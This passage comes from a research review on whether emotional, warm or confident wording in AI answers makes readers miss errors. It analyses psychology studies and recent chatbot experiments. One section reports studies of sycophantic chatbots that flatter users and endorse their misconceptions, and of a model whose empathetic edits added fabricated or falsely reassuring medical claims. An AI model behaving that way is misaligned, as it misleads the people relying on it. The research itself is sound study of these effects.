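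Koch and Forgas (2012) studied mood together with ease of reading. After a film meant to influence their mood, participants judged 30 obscure statements, half of them true, shown in high or low contrast against the background. Forgas reports that people in a positive mood took legibility as a sign of truth, while people in a negative mood did not. Stump and colleagues object that if a good mood encourages people to rely on ease, legibility should have had a larger effect in the positive group than in the neutral one, but the effect appeared to be smaller. The data therefore better support the claim that a bad mood reduces reliance on ease than the claim that a good mood increases it.

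Most of these experiments come from Forgas's own laboratory, and they used films, memories or feedback on a test to change people's moods. A few kind sentences at the start of an AI answer would probably change a reader's mood much less. But Soldat argued in a doctoral thesis that happy or sad cues in a person's surroundings can change how carefully they process arguments without changing their mood. If so, a cheerful tone could signal that the situation is safe even to a reader who feels no happier.

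### Emotional content and logic

Someone checking AI output must sometimes judge whether a conclusion follows, as well as whether each fact is right. Suppose a parent reads that people with a certain infection get a fever, and that their child has a fever, so the child has the infection. The conclusion doesn't follow, because other illnesses also cause fevers. A worried parent may find this harder to see than someone reading the same kind of argument about an overheating machine.

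In *The effect of emotion on interpretation and logic in a conditional reasoning task*, Blanchette (2006) reports three experiments in which participants judged "if p, then q" problems with emotional or neutral content. Participants gave fewer logically correct answers when the content was emotional, whether positive or negative. Because emotional and neutral topics differ in many other ways, Blanchette used conditioning in two of the experiments, repeatedly pairing neutral words with something emotional. Participants made more errors with those words too. They interpreted the "if" statements in much the same way in both conditions, so emotion seems to have disrupted their reasoning rather than their understanding of the statements.

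Emotion can also improve reasoning when it is relevant to the problem. After the terrorist attacks in London in July 2005, Blanchette and colleagues gave reasoning problems to people in London, Manchester, and London, Ontario. Some problems concerned terrorism, some concerned other emotional subjects, and some were neutral. People in London, England, reported stronger emotions than people in Canada and gave more logically correct answers to the terrorism problems. The researchers could not assign people to cities at random, and Londoners had probably been thinking and reading about the attacks more than Canadians had, so knowledge or motivation may explain the result as well as emotion does. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025), which tests emotional framing by language models, summarises Blanchette's work as showing that emotional content can impair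 reasoning and that relevant emotion sometimes improves it.

The distinction suggests that a parent's fear about a child's fever, which is part of the problem they are trying to solve, may do less harm than fear from an unrelated anecdote a writer adds for effect. None of Blanchette's experiments tested this comparison directly.

### Emotion and belief in false news

Studies of fake news have much larger samples and usually include true headlines as well as false ones. Researchers then measure discernment, or how much more people believe the true headlines than the false ones. Discernment is roughly comparable to sensitivity, although a difference between average ratings is not the same as d′.

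In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) asked 409 people how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions, then showed them 20 political headlines, half true and half false. People with stronger feelings of almost any kind, pleasant or unpleasant, believed more of the false headlines. The exceptions were states such as "interested" and "attentive", which have more to do with concentration. People with the strongest negative emotions rated false headlines 1.45 points above the bottom of a four-point scale, compared with 0.50 for those with the weakest. Belief in the true headlines hardly varied with emotion.

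This part of the study measured incidental mood, and its result contradicts Forgas's claim that bad moods make people more sceptical. But the result is only a correlation, and some people may be both more emotional and more credulous for a third reason. One possibility is a habit of choosing high numbers on rating scales, though that should have raised belief in the true headlines too.

Martel and colleagues then ran four experiments with 3,884 people. They told some participants to rely on emotion when judging headlines and others to rely on reason, and in three experiments a control group received neither instruction. On a six-point scale, the control group rated false headlines 1.20 points above the minimum and the emotion group rated them 1.32 points above it, an increase of 10%. Ratings of true headlines did not change significantly. This resembles outcome B in the worked example, where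 the checker misses more errors without wrongly flagging fewer true items, but the effect is small and uncertain. The overall test for a change in discernment was not quite significant (p = 0.069). The effect was clearer in the three experiments on one recruitment platform and absent in the fourth, which used another platform where fewer people followed the instructions.

Telling people to rely on reason did not improve on the control condition. Most people in the control group already reported using far more reason than emotion, so the instruction had little to add. Telling people to trust emotion is also a crude way to imitate emotional text. Participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted, and people checking an AI draft are not normally told to ignore logic.

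In *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues studied feelings that the headlines themselves provoked. In their first study, 998 people each read 16 headlines and chose emojis to show what they felt. They reported some emotion 69% of the time. When they did, their odds of believing a true headline were about 3.3 times as high as when they reported none, and their odds of believing a false one were about 4.2 times as high. Emotion was therefore associated with much greater belief in both true and false headlines, and with a somewhat poorer ability to tell them apart. Belief could also cause the emotion, since a person who believes something terrible has happened has more reason to be upset.

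To test whether emotion was the cause, Bago and colleagues tried to reduce it. In an experiment with 1,007 people, one group tried not to show any feeling while reading, another tried to adopt a detached attitude, and a control group simply read. There was weak evidence that hiding emotion improved discernment, so the researchers repeated that condition in two experiments with about 3,000 people each. They found no benefit in either. They did not check whether participants had felt less, and trying to control feelings might distract readers from the facts. Still, the results give no reason to expect that asking reviewers to stay calm will help them catch errors.

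Anger does not fit the general pattern. Bago and colleagues found that angry readers were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but only when the headlines went against their politics. Lühring and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in misinformation studies*, offer an explanation: most people who were angered by false news were sceptical of it, and may have been angry because they recognised it as false. An older experiment, *Influences of happy, sad and angry moods on the processing of persuasive communication*, put 64 people in a happy, sad or angry mood before they read arguments for fluoridating drinking water. Argument strength mattered most to angry people and least to happy ones, which fits the idea that anger can sharpen scrutiny. Yet Martel and colleagues cite work by Bodenhausen and others in which anger made people rely more on superficial cues. Dolan (2026), in *Feeling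 angry makes people more likely to share news from low-credibility sources*, also reports a study in which morally angry people shared news faster and paid less attention to its source. That study was about sharing, which people often do without judging whether the news is true.

### Emotional wording with the claim held constant

Most research on emotional news compares headlines that differ in both their claims and their wording. *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims* (Phillips, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of each headline with the same core claim, one with strongly emotional language and one without. In the first two experiments, with about 1,000 people each, all the claims were false and the added emotion was negative. Participants in these experiments believed the emotional versions less.

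The third analysis used data from 509 people who each rated 32 headlines, 16 true and 16 false, on a six-point scale. Emotional wording lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.14, so the gap in belief between true and false headlines grew from 1.79 points to 2.00. Readers became more sceptical in general and slightly better at telling true from false, the opposite of what one would expect if emotional language distracted them from the facts.

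That improvement depends on an even mix of true and false claims. If only five claims in 100 are false, emotional wording lowers belief in the false claims by a total of 1.75 points, but it also lowers belief in the true ones by a total of 13.3 points.

Readers seem to have taken the emotional wording as a sign of an unreliable source, and not just reacted to the feelings it stirred. The wording lowered belief even for pairs of headlines that had provoked similar feelings in an earlier test. The reported drop was smaller for pairs that had provoked clearly different feelings, although the paper's discussion describes it as larger. Participants in a worse mood also believed the false claims more, which again conflicts with the idea that bad moods make people sceptical.

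The effect varied widely from claim to claim, and it may not extend to kind or enthusiastic language, because most of the language was negative. The only evidence on positive language comes from Community Notes, a program on the social media platform X in which users write corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. Phillips and colleagues studied 58,358 notes and found that those with more positive or more negative language were rated less helpful. The predicted chance of a "helpful" rating was 63% for notes with little negative language and 49% for notes with a lot. For positive language, it fell only from 58% to 54%. The ratings measured helpfulness rather than accuracy, and emotional notes may have been worse in other ways.

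Doubt caused by wording may also fade. *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters* (Zhou et al., 2025) reports five experiments comparing headlines with and without an opening such as "Shocking!" According to *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025), the 503 people in the first experiment gave lower truth ratings to headlines with the sensational opening. When they rated the same headlines 54 days later without it, their belief had risen. The other experiments found a similar rise after two weeks, even when the researchers reminded people of the original wording. All the information was true and all the participants were Chinese, so nobody has yet shown the same rise for false claims. If it does occur, a reader who doubts an overexcited answer may later accept it, which is a reason to mark doubtful claims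 at once.

### Absorption in a story

Language models often explain things with anecdotes, and some users ask them for whole stories. Green and Brock (2000), in *The role of transportation in the persuasiveness of public narratives*, used "transportation" to mean being absorbed in a story, with one's attention, feelings and mental imagery all focused on its events. They measured it with a questionnaire that included an item on how easily readers could picture what was happening.

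In one experiment, researchers asked 69 people to read a story about a young girl's murder in a shopping mall, then go back and circle any "false notes", meaning parts that did not ring true. More absorbed readers circled fewer. This is one of the few classic experiments in which readers had to mark suspect passages, but the researchers had not planted errors in the story, so they could not tell a correct mark from a false alarm. Absorbed readers may have missed real flaws or made fewer unjustified complaints. The experiment also did not control who became absorbed, and people who found the story implausible to begin with may have been less absorbed for that reason.

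In another experiment, with 258 people, Green and Brock used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and readers then held fewer beliefs that matched the story. This is better evidence that absorption affects belief. Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference, so knowing that a story is invented does not seem to stop it from affecting readers' beliefs.

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning facts from fiction*, had students read short stories that referred to facts about the world correctly, incorrectly or without giving the answer. For instance, a character might call a compass the instrument sailors use to measure the height of stars, when the right answer is a sextant. On a later general knowledge test, students who had read the wrong answer were more likely to give it, even when the right one was fairly well known. They often also believed they had known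 the "fact" before the experiment.

In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio warned some students that the stories they read might contain errors, but these students repeated as many errors on a later test as students who had received no warning. In a second experiment, the researchers warned everyone and wrote the stories at either a sixth-grade or a twelfth-grade reading level. The simpler text should have left readers with more attention for checking, but they picked up as many errors as readers of the harder text. This suggests that simple wording on its own neither protects readers nor does much extra harm, at least when the errors are incidental to a story.

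Having a task to do at each sentence did help. In the third experiment, students pressed a key whenever they noticed an error, and they later repeated fewer errors, though still some. Martel and colleagues mention that Rapp and others similarly reduced the influence of false statements in fiction by having readers check facts and edit the text. Readers can evidently look for errors in a story, but a general warning at the start is not enough to keep them doing it.

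Extra time may not be enough for readers to catch errors either. When Fazio and Marsh (2008) presented stories more slowly, readers later repeated more of the errors, apparently because they had used the time to remember the story better, including its mistakes. Mackie and Worth found that extra time helped happy people evaluate arguments, but those people were judging a case made to them. People reading fiction don't have that reason to use the extra time for checking.

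These studies tested what people learned, which is not quite the same as what they noticed. Someone can notice an error but later forget the correction and repeat the error, or miss it and never think of it again. The studies show that people learn false facts from stories, but not how much the narrative form contributes, because they did not compare the same errors in a story and in a plain list.

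### Predictions for warm and frightening answers

The accounts predict different things for an AI answer with the same facts in a warm or frightening tone.

| Account | Warm answer | Frightening answer |
|---|---|---|
| Readers mistake their mood for a reaction to the claim | They accept more claims, true and false | They accept fewer claims, true and false |
| Good moods reduce effort and bad moods increase it | They tell true from false less well | They tell true from false better |
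| Happy people protect their mood | Happy readers check it closely | Happy readers avoid thinking about it |
| Emotional content disrupts reasoning | They make more logical errors | They make more logical errors, unless the fear is relevant |
| Emotional wording signals an unreliable source | They doubt it more, if they notice the emotion | They doubt it more, especially the false claims |
| Stories absorb readers | They notice fewer errors if it tells a story | They notice fewer errors if it tells a story |

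A warm answer may put readers in a pleasant mood, which should make them more accepting, but readers who notice the emotional language may think the writer is trying to influence them. Which of these happens may depend on how normal the tone seems. People expect a chatbot to be friendly, so "I'm sorry you're going through this" may raise no suspicion, whereas the same sentence would look odd in a news report. The studies of emotional wording used headlines and corrections, where readers probably expect a neutral style.

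The evidence conflicts more sharply on frightening answers. Forgas's experiments and the results of Phillips and colleagues suggest, for different reasons, that such answers should make readers more careful. But Martel and colleagues found that people with stronger negative feelings believed more false news. Stump and colleagues also describe experiments by Hilbig in which people judged statements true more often when the wording stressed the negative side. Later work suggests that this happens mainly when the message is less negative than people expected. If so, a calm warning about a drug's side effects might be more credible than an alarming one.

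The accounts also imply different patterns in reviewers' scores. If readers mistake the mood created by warm writing for evidence that the text is accurate, they should flag fewer errors and fewer correct claims, and reminding them where the feeling comes from should reduce the effect. If warmth makes readers put in less effort, they should flag fewer errors without a matching drop in correct claims flagged, and extra time or an instruction to examine each claim should help more than a reminder. If readers take emotion as a warning sign, they should flag more errors and more correct claims.

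## Experiments on emotional and warm wording in AI text

Two experiments from 2026 come closest to testing these predictions on AI text. In one, people looked for bad reasoning in arguments that language models had made more emotional. The other recorded whether people accepted answers from either a friendly or a neutral chatbot that was wrong half the time. Other experiments have varied warmth or manner, but most did not show participants anything definitely false.

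### Emotional wording and logical fallacies

Chen and colleagues started with 200 short arguments from educational websites about logical fallacies. Each argument contained one of five fallacies: drawing a broad conclusion from a few cases, mistaking coincidence for cause, attacking the person instead of the claim, appealing to popularity, or arguing in a circle. Four language models then wrote a total of four emotional versions of each argument, bringing the set to 1,000.

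The models used three strategies: adding a personal anecdote (storytelling), adding a sentence that described a scene (imagery), and replacing or supplementing neutral words with strongly positive or negative ones (loaded words). One original argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. In the imagery version, a model added a sentence inviting readers to imagine the joy of watching ferrets dart around the room.

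Three raters read each argument. They picked one of the five fallacies or "none", rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5, and chose the emotion they felt most strongly. A label counted as the group's answer if at least two raters chose it.

The main score was F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose 40 arguments attack the person, and the raters give that label to 30 arguments, 24 of them correctly. Precision is the share of their labels that are right, here 24/30, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the real cases that they found, here 24/40, or 0.60. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 0.69. Chen and colleagues calculated F1 for each type of fallacy and took the average.

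| Version | Average F1 | Convincingness (standard deviations from a rater's average) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | −0.03 |
| Imagery | 0.505 | 0.01 |
| Loaded words | 0.473 | −0.07 |
| Storytelling | 0.468 | 0.10 |

Raters' F1 averaged about 0.48 for the emotional versions, about 14.5% lower than for the originals. It was lower for every combination of model and strategy, ranging from 0.380 to 0.533. The share of arguments that raters judged to contain any fallacy fell from about 91% to 86%.

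The emotional versions scored only 0.04 standard deviations higher for convincingness on average, although the average rating of 1.67 out of 5 left plenty of room for a rise. Loaded words made fallacies harder to identify but made the arguments slightly less convincing, so a study that measured only persuasion would have missed their effect on identifying fallacies.

Chen and colleagues call loaded words the most harmful strategy because it had the lowest score for three of the four models. They suggest that a story or an image leaves the original argument intact, while loaded words run through the whole text and obscure the flaw. In line with this, versions with more added words tended to reduce detection less. But length can't be the whole explanation, because storytelling added the most words, about 25 on average in preliminary tests, and still had the lowest average F1.

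### How much of the drop is missed errors

F1 is lower when raters confuse one fallacy with another. But a rater who calls an appeal to popularity a hasty generalisation has still noticed that the reasoning is bad, which matters most to a person checking an AI answer. The drop from 91% to 86% is therefore more relevant than the drop in F1. By a rough calculation, the extra arguments that raters accepted explain at most about half of the fall in F1, even if raters had labelled them all correctly in their original form. The rest probably comes from raters who saw a problem but misnamed the fallacy.

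The drop of five percentage points, from 91% of 200 originals to 86% of 800 rewrites, could also be partly chance. A simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.06. The labels were noisy too, as all three raters chose the same fallacy label for only 28% of arguments.

The more serious problem is that every argument was fallacious. The experiment measured hits but not false alarms, so it can't show whether emotional wording made raters worse at telling fallacious arguments from sound ones or just less willing to flag any argument. If raters would have wrongly flagged the same share of sound arguments in both styles, the drop from 91% to 86% means that d′, the measure of sensitivity, fell by 0.26. If they would instead have flagged 50% of sound arguments in plain wording and 40% in emotional wording, d′ would have been almost unchanged, and emotional wording would only have made them more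 lenient. Including sound arguments in both styles would have distinguished these two explanations.

The rewriting may also have changed the arguments themselves. In one example, the original claims that paranormal activity is real because the writer has experienced it. The storytelling version adds a visit to a haunted hotel where the writer and some friends captured "compelling evidence". A reader who believes this has slightly more reason to accept the conclusion. In another example, a model changed "people who don't like K-pop" to "people who hate K-pop", which refers to a different group of people.

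Two students checked 200 rewrites and found that about 89% preserved the original reasoning. That figure covers eight models and a fourth strategy, vivid language, which Chen and colleagues dropped because it often broke the argument. The four models in the main experiment averaged between 90% and 100%, even with vivid language included. Broken arguments are unlikely to explain the whole drop in detection, but the drop was only five points, so a few of them could explain part of it.

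Even a clear result about fallacies would apply to factual errors only indirectly. Careful readers can spot a fallacy from the text alone, but to spot a wrong boiling point they must know the right one or look it up. Emotional wording might distract people from following an argument without affecting their memory for facts, or discourage them from looking things up without affecting their logic.

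### Felt emotion and fallacy detection

Chen and colleagues also compared raters' performance according to the emotion they reported. These scores are for individual raters instead of majority votes.

| Strongest emotion felt | F1 | p-value compared with no emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.528 | 0.156 |
| Anger | 0.501 | 0.214 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.600 |
| Disgust | 0.461 | 0.663 |
| None | 0.437 | n/a |
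| Sadness | 0.337 | 0.054 |
| Fear | 0.283 | 0.023 |

Raters who felt fear or sadness did worst, and those who felt enjoyment did best. Forgas's experiments, in which bad moods made people more careful, would predict the reverse. The results also don't fit a simple rule that emotion harms reasoning, because raters who felt no emotion scored lower than those who felt enjoyment or anger.

Eight of the 21 possible comparisons between these groups had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one. All eight involved fear or sadness. However, none would remain significant after a strict correction for making 21 comparisons. Raters also chose fear least often, so its score is based on the fewest answers.

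The larger difficulty is that nobody assigned raters to feel an emotion. Detecting an error may cause the emotion, as when a rater gets angry after recognising a personal attack. The topic could also matter, since arguments about disease or crime may be both more frightening and harder to classify than arguments about ferrets. Differences between individual raters may matter too. Three readers of the same argument hardly agreed on what it made them feel, with an average agreement of 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

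Raters reported feeling no emotion for nearly half of the arguments. In the preliminary tests, readers usually recognised an emotion in the rewrite other than the intended one. Because so many raters reported no emotion, the drop in detection may be due more to changes in the text, such as extra material or blurred claims, than to feelings. Chen and colleagues did not compare originals and rewrites among raters who felt no emotion, which would have tested this explanation.

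### A warm chatbot that was often wrong

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and showed a chatbot's answer beside each. Some of the chatbot's answers were right and some were factually wrong. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants.

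The chatbot answered three randomly chosen questions correctly and the other three incorrectly. About half of the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used a warm one. To keep the facts the same, the researchers generated the neutral answers first and had the warm chatbot rewrite them. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emotional words and emojis, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants could also question the chatbot, search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

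Yazan and colleagues used a logistic model, whose coefficients are changes in the natural log of the odds. For agreement with wrong answers, the coefficient for warmth was 0.72, which is an odds ratio of 2.05 (e^0.72). Warmth therefore roughly doubled the odds that a participant would accept a wrong answer. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting one from the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance with the warm one. The table gives the main results, with intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

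| Outcome | Coefficient for warmth | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 0.72 | 2.05 (1.08 to 3.92) | 0.030 |
| Agreeing with a right answer | 0.66 | 1.93 (0.97 to 3.84) | 0.057 |
| Agreeing, all answers together | 0.47 | 1.60 (0.94 to 2.71) | 0.077 |
| Answering correctly, all questions | 0.18 | 1.20 (0.89 to 1.61) | 0.225 |

Warmth has almost the same effect on agreement when the chatbot is wrong (first row) as when it is right (second row). Yazan and colleagues emphasise the first row and conclude that warmth leads people to agree with a chatbot when it is wrong. One result falls just below the conventional limit of p = 0.05 and the other just above it, but this does not mean that the two effects differ. Testing for a difference would require a model in which the effect of warmth can depend on whether the chatbot is right, and they do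 not report one.

The published figures are enough for a rough version of the test. In a logistic model, a person's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is the log odds of accepting a right answer minus the log odds of accepting a wrong one. Warmth raised the log odds by 0.66 for right answers and 0.72 for wrong ones, so it reduced the difference by only 0.06.

Suppose a participant accepts 80 of 100 right answers and 50 of 100 wrong ones from the neutral chatbot. Given the two odds ratios, the same person would accept about 89 right answers and 67 wrong ones from the warm chatbot. Hits (wrong answers rejected) fall from 50 to 33 and false alarms (right answers rejected) from 20 to 11, while d′ falls only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.76. This is close to outcome A in the earlier example.

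A general rise in agreement also fits the accuracy results. Accepting more of the chatbot's answers helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. The chatbot was right half the time, so the two effects would largely cancel out. Participants with the warm chatbot did no worse overall, and their estimated accuracy was slightly higher. On questions where the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was lower with the warm chatbot, but the difference was not statistically significant (coefficient −0.29, p = 0.347). Agreement and accuracy differ on these questions because a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of the two other wrong options.

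### Why the evidence on warmth is weak

The estimates best fit a general rise in agreement, but they are too imprecise to rule out a substantial loss or gain in sensitivity. If the two coefficients are independent, the margin of error on their difference of −0.06 is about ±0.9. A change of 0.9 on this scale corresponds to roughly half a unit of d′, which is more than the drop of 0.4 in outcome B.

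It is also uncertain whether warmth increased agreement at all. Yazan and colleagues tested its effect on accuracy, agreement and three kinds of checking in separate models, and only one result was statistically significant (p = 0.030). With that many tests, one such result is not strong evidence. The result for all answers combined, which uses the most data, was not significant.

The statistical models also adjusted for variables that warmth may have influenced. Participants rated how hard each question was for the chatbot, and how much they trusted chatbots in general, after seeing its warm or neutral answers. Perceived difficulty was among the strongest predictors of disagreement. If warmth made the chatbot seem more capable, adjusting for perceived difficulty would remove part of warmth's effect. Such adjustments can also create differences that were not there, so simply comparing acceptance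 rates between the two groups would have been easier to interpret.

Who took part may also have affected the results. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install a browser extension. Yazan and colleagues also excluded participants who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. This is a reasonable way to remove people who weren't trying, but it may also have removed some of those who relied on the chatbot most.

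The two chatbots differed only modestly in perceived warmth. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the warm one 5.66 and the neutral one 4.78, which is already above the midpoint. A colder chatbot might have produced a larger difference. With only six questions, a single doubtful one also carries a lot of weight. One question was about when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The sources disagreed over whether it was Estonia in 2000 or France in 2009, and Yazan and colleagues counted 2009 as correct.

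Warmth had no clear effect on how much participants checked the chatbot's answers. Those using the warm chatbot were somewhat less likely to open ordinary websites and somewhat more likely to consult other AI tools, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Most people checked either nearly everything or hardly anything, and those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources. These results give little support to the idea that a friendly tone makes people careless, although such large differences between people could easily have hidden a small effect.

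Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth sways people without their noticing when sources conflict. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they had decided whether to trust it. Three said that its enthusiasm or friendliness made them trust it more, while four saw it as a reason for doubt. The other participants' silence is weak evidence of an unconscious effect, since they would also have said nothing if the tone had made no difference to them.

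### Warmth without a right answer

In a second experiment, the same researchers found that warmth could make a chatbot less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, and an AI assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated them. Warm versions of the assistant praised the participant's questions and used emojis. Some versions also explained the arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

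The neutral assistant that did not refer to people's backgrounds was the most persuasive. Participants' confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less on a 100-point scale when the assistant was warm but made no personal references (p = 0.031), and the difference was about the same when a neutral assistant referred to their background. A warm assistant that referred to their background was roughly as persuasive as the neutral one that did not, which suggests that personal references seem natural from a friendly assistant but odd from a neutral one.

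Warmth did not detectably change what people decided. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. The experiment could not test whether warmth hides errors, because the arguments were matters of opinion and a change of mind was neither right nor wrong. But the result is evidence against the assumption that warm wording always makes people more accepting.

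One explanation is that praise and emojis made the assistant seem less competent or too eager to persuade. Participants in the study by Phillips and colleagues similarly doubted headlines with strongly emotional wording. Another possibility is that warmth makes people more likely to accept AI answers mainly when they are unsure, as earlier work cited in the paper found. The trivia questions in the first experiment were obscure and their sources often conflicted, whereas a wrong decision about an imaginary city had no consequences for participants.

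In an older experiment, *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a trivia game with two AI agents. Players saw a question and the beginning of a reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but never the answer. They chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later, gaining points for relying on a right answer and losing points for relying on a wrong one. The two agents were identical except that one began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!"

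Greetings raised the agent's ratings for warmth by about 33% but increased reliance by only 1.7%. The most effective greeting, "I'm happy to help!", increased reliance by 2.9%, while "I'm here to help" made almost no difference. Across players, reliance was more closely related to how competent the agent seemed than to how warm it seemed. The answers were hidden, so the game measured how readily players accepted them but not how well players could tell good answers from bad ones. The small effect suggests that a brief pleasantry matters much less than the doubling of odds in *The Decision to Verify* would imply, though a greeting is also a much weaker treatment than a fully rewritten answer.

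Changing an assistant's manner has also had little effect on decisions in other settings. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three comparable stocks, discussed them with an AI that recommended a particular ranking, and ranked them again. Depending on the conversation, the AI matched its communication style to the participant's personality, framed its arguments around the participant's circumstances and values, did both, or did neither.

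Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35% to 59%, and the new rankings moved toward the AI's recommendation. Matching the style did not reliably change the rankings. Neither affected how correct, trustworthy or likeable people judged the AI to be. Rahman and colleagues also describe a charity experiment in which an AI's personality changed how competent and trustworthy it seemed, but not how much people donated. These results are only indirect evidence about error detection, because a matched style need not be warm and none of the stock rankings was wrong.

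### When the content changes with the tone

Some studies that seem to show harm from a friendly tone also changed what the chatbot said. This is a particular problem in studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them even when they are wrong. A sycophantic chatbot usually sounds warm, but it also gives worse information.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people tried to fix faulty machine learning models with help from two chatbots, one highly sycophantic and one much less so. With the more sycophantic chatbot, they corrected fewer of their own misconceptions, spent more time on unhelpful advice and performed significantly worse. Most did not notice that the chatbot was excessively agreeable. The experiment can't isolate the effect of tone, because a chatbot that endorses a misconception also leaves its user with more errors to find and less help in finding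 them.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary version of a model with one that put accuracy before agreement and two that were sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user in a benchmark kept pushing for a wrong or alternative answer, the accuracy-focused version was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic.

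About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-focused version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and they trusted it less than the ordinary one. But the versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their final emails. The study shows that people can prefer an assistant's manner without getting a better result from it. Neither task had planted errors, so the study can't show whether people would have caught more errors with the accuracy-focused version.

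Editing for tone can also change content unintentionally. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), a language model edited replies to patients to make them more empathetic. Two urologists reviewed 163 edited replies and flagged 32 as containing possible fabrications or clinical inaccuracies. Eleven contained speculative or mistaken medical statements, and in four the new tone offered false reassurance or caused unnecessary fear. A reassuring sentence such as "this is very common and nothing to worry about" is also a medical claim. If a study found that readers missed more errors in the warmer replies than in the originals, this could be partly because the warmer replies contained more errors.

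## Experiments on confident and polished wording in AI text

Confident or polished wording can also make an AI answer more convincing, even if the answer is no warmer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in some of an AI's explanations, varied how confident the explanations sounded, and asked 800 people whether they saw an error. Because some explanations had no flaw, the experiment recorded false alarms as well as missed errors.

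### Confident explanations with planted flaws

Each participant saw one picture of an everyday situation with a short description, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally wrong, and its verdict. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the AI to make similar judgments without human review. They took about seven minutes on average, so most were not rushing.

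A quarter of the explanations were sound, and each of the others had one of three flaws. An omission left out a step the verdict depended on, a contradiction reversed one of the AI's own claims, and a hallucination added a detail found in neither the picture nor the description. GPT-4 then wrote each explanation in a hedged style ("might", "perhaps"), a neutral style ("likely", "suggests") and a confident style ("definitely", "it is evident that"). The three versions were almost the same length.

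The share of people who reported an error fell from 47.0% with neutral wording to 40.5% with confident wording, while agreement and trust hardly changed. In the paper's first version, agreement with correct verdicts averaged 5.11 out of 7 for neutral wording and 4.97 for confident wording, and trust averaged 3.58 for neutral wording and 3.54 for confident wording.

The kind of flaw mattered much more than the tone. The table shows the share of people who reported an error in each kind of explanation and the d′ calculated from those shares.

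| Explanation | Reported an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 15.5% | n/a |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.44 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |

Omissions were the hardest to detect, probably because readers have to supply the missing step themselves. Some readers may also have thought the step too obvious to mention, or not realised that a gap counted as an error. When Park and colleagues asked an AI judge the same general question, it caught only 31% of omissions, but it caught 79% once the prompt defined the three kinds of flaw. Definitions might help human reviewers too, though the experiment did not test this.

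People also seem to have judged the reasoning by its conclusion. When the verdict was correct (that is, it matched the majority view in the data set), 4% of participants reported an error in flawless reasoning, compared with 27% when the verdict was wrong. Wrong verdicts also raised the average detection rate for real flaws from 46% to 69%. By a rough calculation, d′ was lower for wrong verdicts (1.1) than for correct ones (1.6), so disagreeing with the AI made people more suspicious but no better at finding faults. However, participants who reported errors in "flawless" reasoning that led to a wrong moral verdict may have been right.

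### Whether confidence hides flaws or raises the threshold

The 47.0% and 40.5% figures both appear to include flawless explanations, so the drop between them is not a drop in the hit rate. The first version of the paper describes its averages for each tone as covering the three kinds of flaw, but the numbers don't fit that description. For correct verdicts, the three tones average about 35%. The three kinds of flaw alone average 46%, or 35% with the flawless explanations included. The figures for wrong verdicts and those in the revised paper show the same pattern.

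However, according to the appendix to the first version, confident wording lowered the hit rate for all three kinds of flaw, by up to 10 percentage points, with the largest drop for omissions. The text of the paper does not give the false-alarm rate for each tone, which is needed to tell whether sensitivity also fell.

If 15.5% of people reported an error in flawless explanations with neutral wording, the overall average of 47.0% implies a hit rate of 57.5% and a d′ of 1.20. If the false-alarm rate was also 15.5% with confident wording, the average of 40.5% implies that the hit rate fell to 48.8% and d′ to 0.99. But if the false-alarm rate fell to 11.5%, the hit rate would have fallen to 50.2% and d′ would still be 1.20. Only about 67 people read flawless explanations in each tone, so the 4-point difference in false alarms between these two cases is about three people.

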